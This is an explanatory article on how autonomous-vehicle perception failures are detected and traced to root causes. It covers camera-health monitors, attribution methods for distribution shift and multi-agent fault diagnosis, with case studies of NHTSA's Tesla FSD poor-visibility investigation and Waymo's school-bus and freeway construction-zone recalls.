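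These demonstrations show that the parts can work together on a real vehicle, but they give no miss rate or false-alarm rate. The retrained model was tested on the scene it had just learned from, so the test does not show whether it would recognise someone lying on a different road. Aslam and colleagues did not test the planned switch to a simpler backup system that detects objects by their shape in the lidar data.

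### Checking the image against a minimum standard

A camera-health monitor checks whether an image is good enough to use, regardless of the detector's output. The obvious problems to check for are blockage and glare. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists dirt on the sensor window, which creates blind spots, and strong sunlight, which can saturate a sensor and make it miss targets. Tesla's camera degradation detection is one such monitor.

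Aher (2026), in *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis*, trained a network to estimate the severity of 12 problems, including fog, blur, glare and a blocked lens, from a single image. The monitor combines the severities, each between 0 and 1, into a health score:

H = Πᵢ (1 − sᵢ)^kᵢ

Here sᵢ is the severity of problem i, and the exponent kᵢ is larger for more dangerous problems. Because the formula multiplies the terms, one severe problem can make the score low. Glare has an exponent of 1.65, so glare alone gives a score of 0.84 at severity 0.1 and 0.56 at severity 0.3.

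A score of at least 0.9 counts as healthy, and one below 0.6 as critical. If the score falls in between, the vehicle might leave more distance to the car ahead or check the camera against other sensors. If the score is critical, it might warn the driver, hand over control or carry out a minimal-risk manoeuvre, such as a controlled stop. Aher stresses that each manufacturer would have to set these limits for its own vehicles.

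In tests with artificially degraded images, seven problems cut YOLOv8's average precision by a fifth, and in each case the health score fell below 0.8 first. The average lead was 0.47 on the severity scale, which does not translate directly into seconds of warning. Glare was not among the seven because it never reduced overall precision that much. The health score may therefore raise alarms for glare that YOLOv8 handles well on average, though a good average can hide a failure to detect one washed-out pedestrian. The monitor also maps the unreliable parts of the image, which would show whether the glare covers the crossing.

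Real faults are messier than simulated ones. Without further training, Aher's monitor identified real fog, rain and snow with 84.2% balanced accuracy, but no dataset had true health scores to check it against. *VALISENS* (2025) trained its classifier partly on physically induced camera faults, then ran road tests with a broken lens and a lens partly covered by a leaf. Neither approach can detect a failure on a good image, such as when the detector misses a wheelchair user in clear daylight, because the camera is still healthy.

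### Acting on an unreliable alarm

Combining monitors catches more failures but also raises more false alarms. Dario and colleagues combined three monitors on their runway images, 20.2% of which the detector got wrong. One checked whether the aircraft was within its intended approach path, another was the OOD monitor described above, and the third checked whether the detector's internal values stayed within the ranges seen during correct detections. Each caught 20% to 23% of the errors on its own, and together they caught 48%. But the combination also rejected 39% of the images the detector had handled correctly, and Dario and colleagues conclude that even the individual monitors reject too many correct results for safety-critical use.

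The acceptable false-alarm rate depends on how the car responds to an alarm. A car that braked 24 times a minute for no reason would be dangerous, so an alarm as weak as TRIM's could at most contribute to a decision to slow down. Yatbaz and colleagues recommend using TRIM alongside other evidence.

Saving a recording is a much less disruptive response, but a weak monitor is not very selective. At its less sensitive setting, TRIM would flag about 28% of all frames to capture half of the failures. Saving the same number of frames at random would capture about 28% of the failures. If a washed-out pedestrian triggers no alarm, engineers may never receive the recording they most need.

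## How is the root cause of a perception failure found?

Suppose the company in the sunny city does have a recording of a missed pedestrian. The recording shows that the sun was low, but low sun is only the trigger. Engineers still have to find the root cause.

### From a recording to a tested cause

Engineers first preserve the raw sensor data, the output of each component, and the exact software version and settings, because the fleet may be running a newer version by the time they investigate. Then they find when the failure happened. Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026), in *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, studied driverless mining trucks, whose operators often write the fault report after the truck has stopped. The reported time can be several minutes late, but an automated log search requires a time accurate to within a few seconds. The researchers' software therefore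 looks for the last moment of normal operation and the first error.

The engineers then replay the failure by feeding the recorded sensor data through the same software and checking whether the detector misses the pedestrian again. If it detects the pedestrian this time, the cause may be the timing between components or something the vehicle never recorded. Replay can test perception but not the whole drive, because the recorded images stay the same even if the corrected software would have braked earlier.

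If the miss recurs, the engineers check the image, the detector's boxes and the tracker's output, in that order, to find where the pedestrian is first missing. They then list possible causes and test each by changing one thing.

| Suspected cause | What the engineers change | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | Run the previous software version on the same recording | The old version detects the pedestrian |
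| Sensor fault | Film the same street at the same hour with a clean or new camera | The detector works on the new images |
| Threshold too high | Lower the threshold and replay | The pedestrian had a box that scored just below it |
| Coverage gap | Retrain with added low-sun images | Misses fall on low-sun recordings kept out of training |
| Fault in an upstream component | Replace that component's output with the correct one | The pedestrian reappears downstream |

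A retraining test needs a control, because a detector may improve with any extra images. If adding overcast images helps as much as adding the same number of low-sun images, a lack of low-sun examples probably did not cause the failure.

A cause that survives these tests should also explain the other incidents. If the detector has a coverage gap in low sun, its misses should cluster at low sun angles in both cities. If half of the misses happened at noon, there is a second cause or the first one is wrong.

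### Correcting one component at a time

A system that combines several sensors can lose a pedestrian in many places. The camera-and-lidar version of Autoware, an open-source driving system, has ten perception modules. Wang, Zhou and colleagues, in *Interventional Root Cause Analysis of Failures in Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception Systems*, automate the search for the faulty ones. Their software compares each module's output with the objects actually present and records four yes-or-no indicators:

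V = (missing object, ghost object, wrong class, parameter error)

A parameter error is a position, size or speed that is wrong by more than a set amount. A module that loses a pedestrian and makes no other mistake has V = (1, 0, 0, 0).

These indicators don't identify the cause, because a tracker that receives no pedestrian will report none either. The software therefore intervenes. It replaces a module's output with the correct objects, runs the scene again and checks whether the failure disappears. A simulator supplies the correct objects, or recorded event logs do so for a real car. The search works as follows:

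1. Where two branches merge, the software corrects the branch with the fewest upstream modules. If the merged output becomes right, it keeps that branch and drops the others. If the output stays wrong, it drops the corrected branch and marks the merging module as faulty, since that module had a correct input and failed to use it.
2. In the chain that remains, it corrects the first half of the modules. If the failure persists, the second half contains a fault.
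3. It then examines the first half separately, and judges it by that half's own output, so that a fault further down cannot hide one further up.
4. It keeps halving until it has classified every module.

Wang and colleagues tested the method by recreating, in the CARLA simulator, seven groups of real faults that developers had reported to the Autoware project. They compared it with three earlier methods. AID combines statistical debugging with interventions but assumes a single root cause. DVCA uses a binary search that stops at the first cause it finds, and RCD comes from the diagnosis of cloud services.

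| Method | Named modules that were not at fault | Faulty modules missed |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 4% | 5% |
| AID | 6% | 35% |
| DVCA | 11% | 44% |
| RCD | 54% | 50% |

The new method needed about three interventions and under five minutes per failure. The scores in the table are generous because they compare each answer only with the causal path it matches best. A failure often has several such paths, and engineers could repair any of them. On the camera-and-lidar system, the method's F1 score, which drops when an answer includes wrong modules or misses right ones, was 97% by this measure. It fell to 78% when the answer had to include the modules on every path. The method is therefore better at finding one workable repair than at finding every weakness.

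The researchers also drove a real car with one camera and one lidar, and it failed to detect a pedestrian standing about 13 metres ahead, close to a parked car. The analysis indicated a fault in the module that groups lidar points into objects. When the researchers corrected that module's output, the system detected and tracked the pedestrian. In another case, a simulated vehicle stopped in front of an uphill ramp. The analysis ruled out the object-recognition modules as the cause. The planning software was using unfiltered lidar points and treating the slope as an obstacle.

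The method assumes that each fault on a path is enough to cause the failure alone. Wang and colleagues found no exceptions in Autoware's fault reports, but a slightly late camera frame and a slightly strict fusion rule might together make the system miss a pedestrian, even if neither would do so alone. The search also identifies only the module at fault. For the sunny city it would return "camera detector", and the cause could still be a coverage gap, a regression or a change in the images.

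### Dividing a rise in the miss rate

When the miss rate has risen over thousands of labelled encounters, engineers can try to divide the rise among changes in the data. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, split it into three parts. Let R_old(x) and R_new(x) be the miss rates for an input x before and after the change, and let E stand for an average over the old inputs, the new inputs or a "shared" mix:

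rise = {E_shared[R_old] − E_old[R_old]} + E_shared[R_new − R_old] + {E_new[R_new] − E_shared[R_new]}

The change in a model's miss rate between two periods can be split into three parts. The first grows when difficult but familiar inputs become more common. The second is the change in miss rate on a shared mix of inputs, and the third covers inputs that were rare or absent before. The shared mix gives most weight to inputs that are common in both periods. If p(x) and q(x) are an input's old and new frequencies, its weight is proportional to p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

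In the earlier example, glare rose from 0.5% to 2% of frames after the move. Suppose that the miss rate in glare also rises, from 20% to 30%, because the sun sits lower, while the rate elsewhere stays at 1%. Misses then rise from 1,095 to 1,580 per 100,000 frames, an increase of 485. Glare makes up about 0.8% of the shared mix, which gives:

| Part | What changes | Extra misses per 100,000 frames |
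|---|---|---|
| More of the familiar difficult inputs | Glare goes from 0.5% to 0.8% of frames, at the old miss rates | 58 |
| Different miss rate for the same inputs | The miss rate in glare goes from 20% to 30%, with glare at 0.8% | 80 |
| More of the inputs that used to be rare | Glare goes from 0.8% to 2% of frames, at the new miss rates | 347 |

Greater exposure to glare therefore accounts for 405 of the extra misses, and the higher miss rate in glare for 80.

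The software can't measure how often every possible image occurs, so it trains a classifier to tell old images from new ones. Images that the classifier can't confidently assign to either period get the most weight in the shared mix. The calculation still needs correct labels for images from both periods.

The answer also depends on what the engineers recorded. In this example the sun was lower, but the "glare" tag doesn't record the sun's height, so the change appears as a higher miss rate for the same input. If they had recorded sun angle, some or all of those 80 misses would have counted toward the exposure parts. Cai and colleagues showed the same effect with census data. A model trained to predict employment in West Virginia was right 70% of the time there and 61% in Maryland. The model's inputs left out education, and the method attributed much of the loss to a changed relation between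 inputs and answers. When they added education and retrained on West Virginia alone, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

### Attribution by Shapley values

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, divide the loss in another way, with a formula from game theory called the Shapley value. They treat each possible change as a player, and v(C) is the loss of performance when only the changes in the set C have happened. The share of change i is

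φᵢ = average, over every order in which the changes could occur, of [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)]

where C contains the changes that come before i in that order. In the glare example, greater exposure adds 285 misses if it comes first and 435 if it comes second, so its share is 360. The higher miss rate adds 50 or 200, so its share is 125. The total is still 485, but the division differs from the 405 and 80 above. Neither is a mistake. Of the extra misses, 150 occur only because glare became both more common and harder, and each method has its own rule for dividing them.

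The Shapley method can handle many changes at once, but engineers must first supply a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which. Zhang and colleagues show why the data can't replace this graph. They construct two cases, one where a change in the input alters the answer and one where a change in the answer alters the input. A simple model loses exactly the same amount of performance in both, but the correct attributions of that loss are opposite.

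If the graph is plausible, the method can guide a repair. In one test, a model trained on intensive-care patients in the Midwestern US did worse on patients in the South. The researchers had removed many older patients from the Midwestern data, and the method attributed 29.5% of the loss to the age difference. Adding older patients to the training data reduced the loss by 36.6%. On tumour images from five hospitals, the method attributed most of the lost accuracy to changes in the images rather than in how images relate to diagnoses.

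Despite that result, input changes are not a safe default explanation for a failure. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) cites a survey of many datasets in which concept shift contributed most to the loss. Input changes and concept shift are also hard to separate in images. *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Calibration of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) argues that they almost always occur together, because noise that changes an image also makes its correct class more ambiguous.

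A model's score can change because the labels changed. In *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025) used Shapley values to attribute changes in the score of a model that outlines multiple sclerosis lesions in brain scans, using 53 patients from four centres. When they tested the model against a different annotator's outlines, annotation style accounted for 7.4 percentage points of the change in score on average, and the scans for 1.6. When they tested it on data from a different centre, the scans accounted for 6.5 points and annotation for 2.6. The results varied widely from case to case, and the standard deviation was larger than the average for all four figures.

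### What would each repair recover?

An attribution divides up a past loss, but a company also has to choose what to repair now. The counterfactual tests of Leest and colleagues estimate this directly. If V is the model's performance, the gain from repairing fault j is

gain = V(current conditions with j repaired) − V(current conditions)

In the glare example, bringing the miss rate in glare back to 20% would prevent 200 misses per 100,000 frames. That is more than either attribution method assigned to the increase in the miss rate, because glare is now more common. The company can't undo the increase in glare, which contributed more to the rise in misses, but it can make the detector better than it was before the move. Cutting the miss rate in glare to 1% would prevent 580 misses per 100,000 frames. This is more than the whole rise, because the detector was already poor in glare. The most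 valuable repair may therefore be closing a coverage gap that caused none of the recent rise.

Leest and colleagues estimate such gains by running the model with and without each recreated fault, on old cases reweighted to match the current population. They illustrate this by adding five simulated data faults over 12 weeks to the data of a model that predicts which customers will leave a music-streaming service. In week 6, a failed database join affected many customers, but repairing it would have gained little, while correcting a payment code would have gained the most. In week 9, correcting a currency unit had by far the largest estimated gain, but the estimate was slightly below zero when based on the old mix of customers. The method missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, which also occurred without the simulated faults. The researchers did not establish its cause.

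All of these tests used tabular data, and most assumed that the engineers had identified every fault correctly. The estimates were worse when four faults occurred at once and only some of them were known.

### Looking for what the failures share

When engineers have many failures and no likely cause, they can look for what the failures have in common. In slice discovery, a network turns each image into a list of numbers so that similar images lie close together, and software looks for regions where errors are unusually frequent. Spotlight and Domino, both from 2022, work this way. Domino uses a network trained on images and text together, so it can also describe a region in words, such as "people in dark coats at dusk".

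A description of what the failures have in common can be convincing but wrong. Suppose a company checks 20 missed pedestrians against 200 tags, each of which applies to 10% of all encounters and is unrelated to the misses. Each tag has about a 1.1% chance of appearing in six or more of the misses, at least three times its usual rate, so about two of the 200 tags will do so by chance. If those tags are "umbrella" and "parked van", an engineer who sees only those two may easily think of a reason why umbrellas or parked vans confuse the detector.

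Fresh recordings will rule out most chance patterns, because a high miss rate that arose by chance is unlikely to recur, but they won't rule out a feature that merely accompanies the real cause. For example, dark coats are common in winter, when the sun is low, so if low sun were the real cause, the model would still miss people in dark coats at a high rate in new data. To separate the effects of coat color and low sun, the engineers could film people in dark and light coats on the same street under the same sun.

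A slice with a high miss rate may not explain a recent rise in the overall miss rate, since the model may always have done badly on that slice. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) distinguishes finding weak subgroups from explaining a change in performance for this reason. Slice discovery is most useful for suggesting a cause, which engineers then test by changing it.

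### Ranking hypotheses with language models

Language models can now help propose causes. Seegers and colleagues built a system of cooperating AI agents for Volvo's driverless mining trucks. It takes a short fault report and a recording of several gigabytes, and returns a timeline of events, a ranked list of possible causes and the places in the code where each might lie.

An early theory can bias the agents just as it can bias people. If the person who filed the report suggested a cause, the system removes the suggestion from the shared description and gives it to a single agent, which must look for evidence for and against it. Other agents work separately. One builds a fault tree, which traces the symptom back through the combinations of events that could produce it. Another looks for less obvious explanations, a third follows messages through the code, and a fourth checks recent code changes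 for a regression. The system ranks a cause higher when several agents reach it independently.

The researchers tested the system on 12 past incidents whose fixes they knew, and hid all later code and discussion from it. They compared it with a single agent that used the same language model and tools.

| Result | Several agents | Single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty file among the top three hypotheses | 10 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
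| Faulty file in the first hypothesis | 8 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Faulty function among the top three | 6 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Median cost per incident | $8.69 | $0.94 |

A difference of two incidents could easily be due to chance. Finding the right file is also easier than explaining the failure. Two of the company's engineers judged whether any of the top three hypotheses identified the defect. One accepted a hypothesis in nine incidents and the other in four. In three incidents the system named a file or module that the fix had changed, but neither engineer accepted its explanation.

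One incident shows a weakness of ranking hypotheses by agreement among agents. A truck had stopped at the edge of a ramp, and in some repeated runs it drove onto the edge. The person who reported it blamed the speed control. All three of the single agent's hypotheses followed that theory and missed the defect. In the larger system, one agent that had never seen the theory found the real defect, which was that briefly going too fast switched off the search for dangerous terrain. The system ranked this hypothesis third because no other agent had found it. Discarding reporters' theories would have been a mistake too, because in another incident only the agent that examined the reporter's theory found the right answer.

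A more serious problem is that the timeline may not show why a pedestrian was missed. It consists mainly of departures from expected behaviour, and Seegers and colleagues warn that it can omit a cause that leaves no anomaly, such as a missing message. A washed-out pedestrian for whom the detector produces no box may be such a case. The 12 incidents came from all parts of the driving software, so the success rate is weak evidence of how well the method finds the causes of perception failures.

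### The same outcome for a different reason

Engineers can also test a suspected cause in a simulator, but a simulated failure is good evidence about a real one only if both have the same cause. For example, a detector may miss a pedestrian on the road because low sun saturates the camera's pixels and hides the person's outline, but miss the same pedestrian in the simulator because the rendered coat has an unfamiliar texture. A better coat texture would then fix only the simulated failure.

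In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this difference. For each image, their software searched for a very small change to the pixels that moved the model's output by a set amount. The pixels that changed most formed a map of the evidence the output depended on. They then compared the map for each real image with the map for its synthetic counterpart. They used 96 real driving images, ten image generators and three model outputs (steering angle, drivable area and lane lines), which gave 2,880 comparisons.

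In 426 of the pairs, about 15%, the synthetic image ranked well for appearance and output agreement but badly for evidence agreement. On 60 further pairs from two other scenes, output agreement was almost unrelated to evidence agreement, with rank correlations between −0.02 and −0.07. The 15% depends on the researchers' ranking rule, so it does not estimate how often simulators are misleading. The maps are approximations, and the pairs all came from one collection of driving scenes. Still, the near-zero correlations are a good reason not to treat matching outputs as proof of the same cause.

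Intervening is a more direct way to check whether a simulated failure has the same cause as the real one. If shading the lens on the real car lets the model detect the pedestrian, removing the glare in the simulator should too, and changing the pedestrian's coat should have little effect in either setting. The case of the missed pedestrian beside the parked car comes close to meeting this standard. In a similar simulated failure, the lidar-grouping module also merged a person with a nearby vehicle, and correcting that module solved the problem on the real car.

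### When several causes remain

Even a good method can't always narrow a failure to one cause. Suppose the company moved to the sunny city, updated its software and changed its camera supplier in the same week. Every new recording then combines all three changes, so reweighting old data can't separate them. Replay can isolate the effect of the software update by running the old version on the new recordings, but it can't do the same for the camera, because nobody can film that evening again with the old one. Staggering the changes, as was done with the upgrades to the Scottish X-ray machines, would have avoided the problem.

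Missing records also make the cause harder to find. If the vehicle saved the detector's boxes but not its images, engineers can't run another version of the detector on the same scene, and they may never learn whether the lens was dirty. The method of Zhang and colleagues assumes that someone has recorded every variable in the causal graph. It also works by giving more weight to old examples of whatever became common, so it can't account for an increase in glare if the old city had none.

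The root cause is hardest to find when there has been only one incident. Lowering the threshold, adding low-sun images to the training set or fitting a lens hood might each have enabled the model to detect the missed pedestrian, but engineers can't tell from one recording which change would protect the next pedestrian. To find out, they have to wait for more low-sun encounters or film them.

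## Why do root-cause investigations take months?

The automated search for faulty modules in Autoware took under five minutes per failure, but the researchers started with a complete record of each failure and a list of the objects actually present. A company may first have to discover that a failure happened on the road, then find similar events and decide which belong together. After the repair, it has to wait for enough new encounters with similar situations to see whether the failures have stopped.

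Two US cases have enough dated documents to show what takes so long. In one, cars using Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-assistance system, crashed in glare and other poor visibility. In the other, Waymo's robotaxis drove past stopped school buses. Most of the dates below come from NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the first stage of the Tesla investigation, and from Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

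| Point on the timeline | Tesla in poor visibility | Waymo and school buses |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | Unknown; the move to cameras alone began in mid-2021 | Software released on 20 August 2025 and broadly deployed in mid-September |
| First known failure | Fatal crash on 28 November 2023, the earliest that NHTSA dates | 22 September 2025 |
| Pattern noticed | By 17 October 2024, when NHTSA opened its evaluation | October 2025 |
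| Cause established | Not yet | October 2025, for one behaviour |
| Fix deployed | Work began on 28 June 2024; deployment date unknown to NHTSA in March 2026 | 5 to 17 November 2025 |
| Fix confirmed | Not yet | Not yet; NHTSA began reviewing the fix on 6 November 2026 |

### Tesla's crashes in poor visibility

Tesla's FSD relies on cameras alone. When the company began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it introduced a degradation detection system, a runtime monitor meant to recognise when visibility is too poor for the cameras and warn the driver. NHTSA is investigating whether this monitor fails in conditions such as glare or airborne dust.

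In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the monitor either failed to detect the poor visibility or gave no warning until just before impact. Tesla's responses also revealed further crashes in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. A better monitor would give the driver more time to react, but it wouldn't help FSD detect the other vehicle. Investigators may therefore have two root causes to find, one in the detector and one in the monitor.

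The first delay was the seven months between the fatal crash and 27 June 2024, when Tesla reported it to NHTSA. NHTSA doesn't explain this gap. Tesla began work on an update to the monitor the day after the report, which suggests that its engineers suspected the monitor soon after examining the crash. The dates don't prove that the crash prompted the work, or show whether Tesla learned of the crash late or knew about it for months before reporting it.

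Almost four more months passed before NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, the first formal stage of a defect investigation. By then it had reports of four crashes in poor visibility.

The preliminary evaluation lasted 17 months, during which NHTSA identified nine incidents, one of them fatal. Tesla told the agency that "internal data and labeling limitations" had prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes that happened with FSD engaged. If crash records don't reliably show whether FSD was on, a search for FSD crashes will miss an unknown number of them. NHTSA believes these limitations could have led to under-reporting for parts of the period.

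Tesla says it has improved the system. Its own analysis found that the updated monitor may have affected three of the nine incidents if the cars had been running it. A warning can affect a crash without preventing it, though, and the other six incidents would still need a different remedy. Tesla also said publicly in April 2025 that it had developed "direct photon-counting" and that this eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare.

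On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of investigation, and expanded it from 2.4 million vehicles to about 3.2 million. The agency raised concerns about both the monitor Tesla first deployed and the updated version. It still didn't know when the update had reached customers or which cars had it. It also added six recent incidents that may be related. NHTSA has not found that a defect exists.

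Drift isn't needed to explain failures in low sun and dust, since both were on the roads long before 2021. A camera system that never handled them well has a coverage gap or a sensor limit. If the loss of radar exposed that weakness, the change was in Tesla's system rather than in road conditions. Telling these explanations apart would require tests with and without radar, or with old and new software, on recordings of the same conditions.

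### Waymo's school-bus regression

Waymo's vehicles have a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the vehicles predict what other road users intend to do. According to Waymo, a vehicle that had stopped or was stopping for a school bus could then wrongly determine that it was in the way and drive on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

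The path-clearing feature already existed and caused no such trouble until the predictions changed. An upstream update harmed a downstream component, as with Wu and colleagues' better depth model. The failure was therefore a regression. It lay in prediction and planning, because the vehicle had recognised the bus well enough to yield to it.

Drift could have added to the problem, although nobody has shown that it did. The release came out around the start of the school year, when school buses return to the roads, so encounters with them would have risen even with the old software. Waymo's engineers were investigating "increased rates" of passing buses, which suggests they accounted for the number of encounters, but the company published no rates.

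Waymo dates the first known event to 22 September 2025, about a week after the broad deployment. A vehicle slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Field monitoring detected the event, but Waymo only later determined that it was the first of its kind. On the same day in Atlanta, a Waymo vehicle stopped at a side street, then drove around the front of a school bus and along its side while students were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation of that incident on 17 October because of media coverage (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Neither Waymo nor NHTSA has said whether the two accounts describe the same event.

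Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October, and on 30 October a safety committee decided to release a fix outside the normal schedule. The first vehicles received it on 5 November and the last on 17 November. A gradual rollout limits the damage if the new software is faulty, but this one left some vehicles with the old software for up to 12 more days.

Eight weeks passed between the first known event and the last vehicle update. It probably helped that Waymo owns every affected vehicle and knows which software each one runs, and that the problem began soon enough after a release to make a regression an obvious possible cause. Tesla, by contrast, sells its cars to customers, and it couldn't reliably list the crashes in which FSD was engaged.

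### Violations after the fix

Waymo told the Austin school district on 5 November that its software updates were in place. In a 20 November memo, the district counted five violations since 5 November, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Some of the five may have involved vehicles still waiting for the update, but that can't explain the later violations. CBS News (2025) reported a 20th citation by 1 December, and Austin's count reached 24 by mid-January.

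In early December the district lent Waymo seven school buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test with two of the company's cars. The district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, said two or three more violations followed the test.

These numbers are too small to show whether the November update worked. The district put the rate at about 1.5 violations a week in its letter of 20 November, according to Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem*. The count then rose from 19 to 24 in about eight weeks. If the schools were closed for two of those weeks, the old rate would have produced about nine violations instead of five. Even if nothing had improved, five or fewer would occur about 12% of the time, so the count is consistent with either a partial fix or no fix.

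One of the January violations had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal board that investigates transport accidents, describes what happened in Austin on 12 January 2026. In clear daylight, a Waymo vehicle was the first to stop for a bus that was picking up students on the other side of the road. It then sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who advises the vehicle, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the vehicle drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus. The board has not yet determined the probable cause.

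On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its original evaluation and opened a recall query, which examines whether a recall remedy was adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), most of the incidents the agency had identified came after Waymo completed the fix, and the agency wants to know what caused them.

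Most of the Waymo school bus incidents that NHTSA counted came after the software fix, but the period after the fix was much longer, so the fix may still have lowered the rate. Suppose ten incidents occurred in the two months before the fix and 15 in the following year. Then 60% came after it, but the monthly rate fell from 5 to 1.25. The real numbers aren't public. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) found that NHTSA had marked the total as confidential.

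Waymo replied that it has made "significant improvements" around school buses and has received no citations since March. If this account is complete, it is good evidence that violations in Austin became much rarer. At 1.5 violations a week, the chance of four school weeks without one is about one in 400, and the period since March includes well over four school weeks, even excluding the summer holidays. But a citation requires a camera or a witness, and other cities may record fewer violations than Austin does.

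Waymo and NHTSA could both be right if violations continued for about four months after the November update and then became rare. In that case, a later change to the software or to the remote assistants' work, rather than the recall remedy, made them rare, and the cause Waymo identified in October was only part of the explanation.

### Waymo's overall crash record

Waymo has often answered criticism by citing its own safety figures. It says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, according to CarScoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). When it announced the school-bus recall, it also said they had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, as quoted in Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025).

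Even if both are accurate, they contain almost no information about school buses. Waymo reported no collisions related to the bus behaviour, so these events don't affect a crash rate. They were also rare for the distance driven. Waymo linked 12 citations to the behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November. NHTSA estimated that the fleet drove about two million miles a week, which works out to roughly one related citation for every 1.2 million miles.

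A relevant comparison would use the share of stopped school buses that Waymo's vehicles and human drivers each pass illegally. Waymo's Safety Board reviewed human rates before deciding on the recall, but the company's recall report doesn't include them. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman, a specialist in autonomous-vehicle safety, makes a rough comparison between 24 violations by about 200 Waymo cars in Austin and an estimate that about 1% of the area's human drivers have been caught doing the same. But a robotaxi may drive all day and meet far more buses than a private car. Without the number of encounters, neither Koopman's comparison nor Waymo's crash record shows whether Waymo's vehicles or human drivers are safer around school buses.

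### Construction zones

Waymo's failures at freeway roadworks in 2026 also recurred after the company had tried to correct them. In April, six of its vehicles drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had taken operational measures to improve its response to closures. On 18 May, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The company again restricted freeway driving, recalled 3,871 vehicles, began updating them on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June.

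Eight more closed-lane incidents followed between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November, as CarScoops reports. California then barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, calling their repeated entry into active construction zones an imminent hazard to public safety. Waymo halted freeway trips nationwide and issued a second recall, of 4,488 vehicles. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo was still working on a remedy when it announced the recall, and that the company said the incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

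About three months passed between the return to freeways and the start of the autumn incidents. Closed lanes differ in their signs, cones and layout, so a summer without incidents could mean only that the update worked on the closures the fleet encountered. The second recall also covers a newer generation of the driving system, which the June recall did not. Either the variety of closures or the newer system could explain why the problem returned, as could an incomplete fix.

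### Events that nobody counted

When NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation in October 2025, it listed one incident, in Atlanta, but considered earlier ones very likely because of how far the fleet drives. Five weeks later, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from the director of NHTSA's defects office to Waymo, cited 19 incidents that Austin had documented.

Austin's school district could document the failures because it had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024. A district without cameras would have to rely on witnesses. The cars' own recordings help only if someone knows what to look for, because a car that slows, waits and drives on without a collision may look normal in a log.

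The counts also disagree because Austin counted vehicles that illegally passed a stopped bus, while Waymo counted only the 12 citations it linked to one particular behaviour. At least seven of Austin's 19 incidents are therefore missing from Waymo's figure. Some may not have led to a citation, while others may fall outside Waymo's dates or have had another cause. Bot Mutiny could not explain why NHTSA's table lists only eight citations from Austin.

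Such disagreements delay a diagnosis because the conclusion can depend on which events engineers include. The faulty prediction may explain every incident in which the vehicle stopped and set off again, but only some of the illegal passes overall. An investigator therefore needs the full list of illegal passes first, and someone has to watch the recordings to label what the vehicle did in each case.

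### Several causes behind one symptom

Koopman argues that the recall's explanation doesn't match the videos. In many of them the vehicle didn't visibly slow, and the vehicles that stopped and set off again generally weren't moving out of the bus's way. Hafezizadeh also described some vehicles that didn't stop. At least three sequences of events may therefore lead to the same violation.

| What the vehicle does | Who describes it | Would correcting the faulty priority prevent it? |
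|---|---|---|
| Yields, then drives on because the software treats it as blocking the bus | Waymo | Yes |
| Passes without visibly slowing | Koopman and Hafezizadeh | Probably not |
| Stops, asks a person about the signals and receives a wrong answer | NTSB | No |

The second row is the least certain. A vehicle that never slows may have failed to detect the bus, misread its lights or planned incorrectly, and video from outside the vehicle can't show which. To find out, the engineers would need the vehicle's internal records and the kind of replay described in the previous section. The November release included other changes to behaviour around school buses, some of which may have addressed this failure.

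The third row also has more than one possible root cause. The vehicle had stopped correctly but still had to ask the assistant about a bus with flashing lights in daylight, and the assistant gave a wrong answer. Better training for assistants, a clearer camera view or a detector that recognised the signals with more confidence might each have prevented the violation. A rule that keeps the vehicle stopped while its own sensors show an extended stop arm might also have prevented it.

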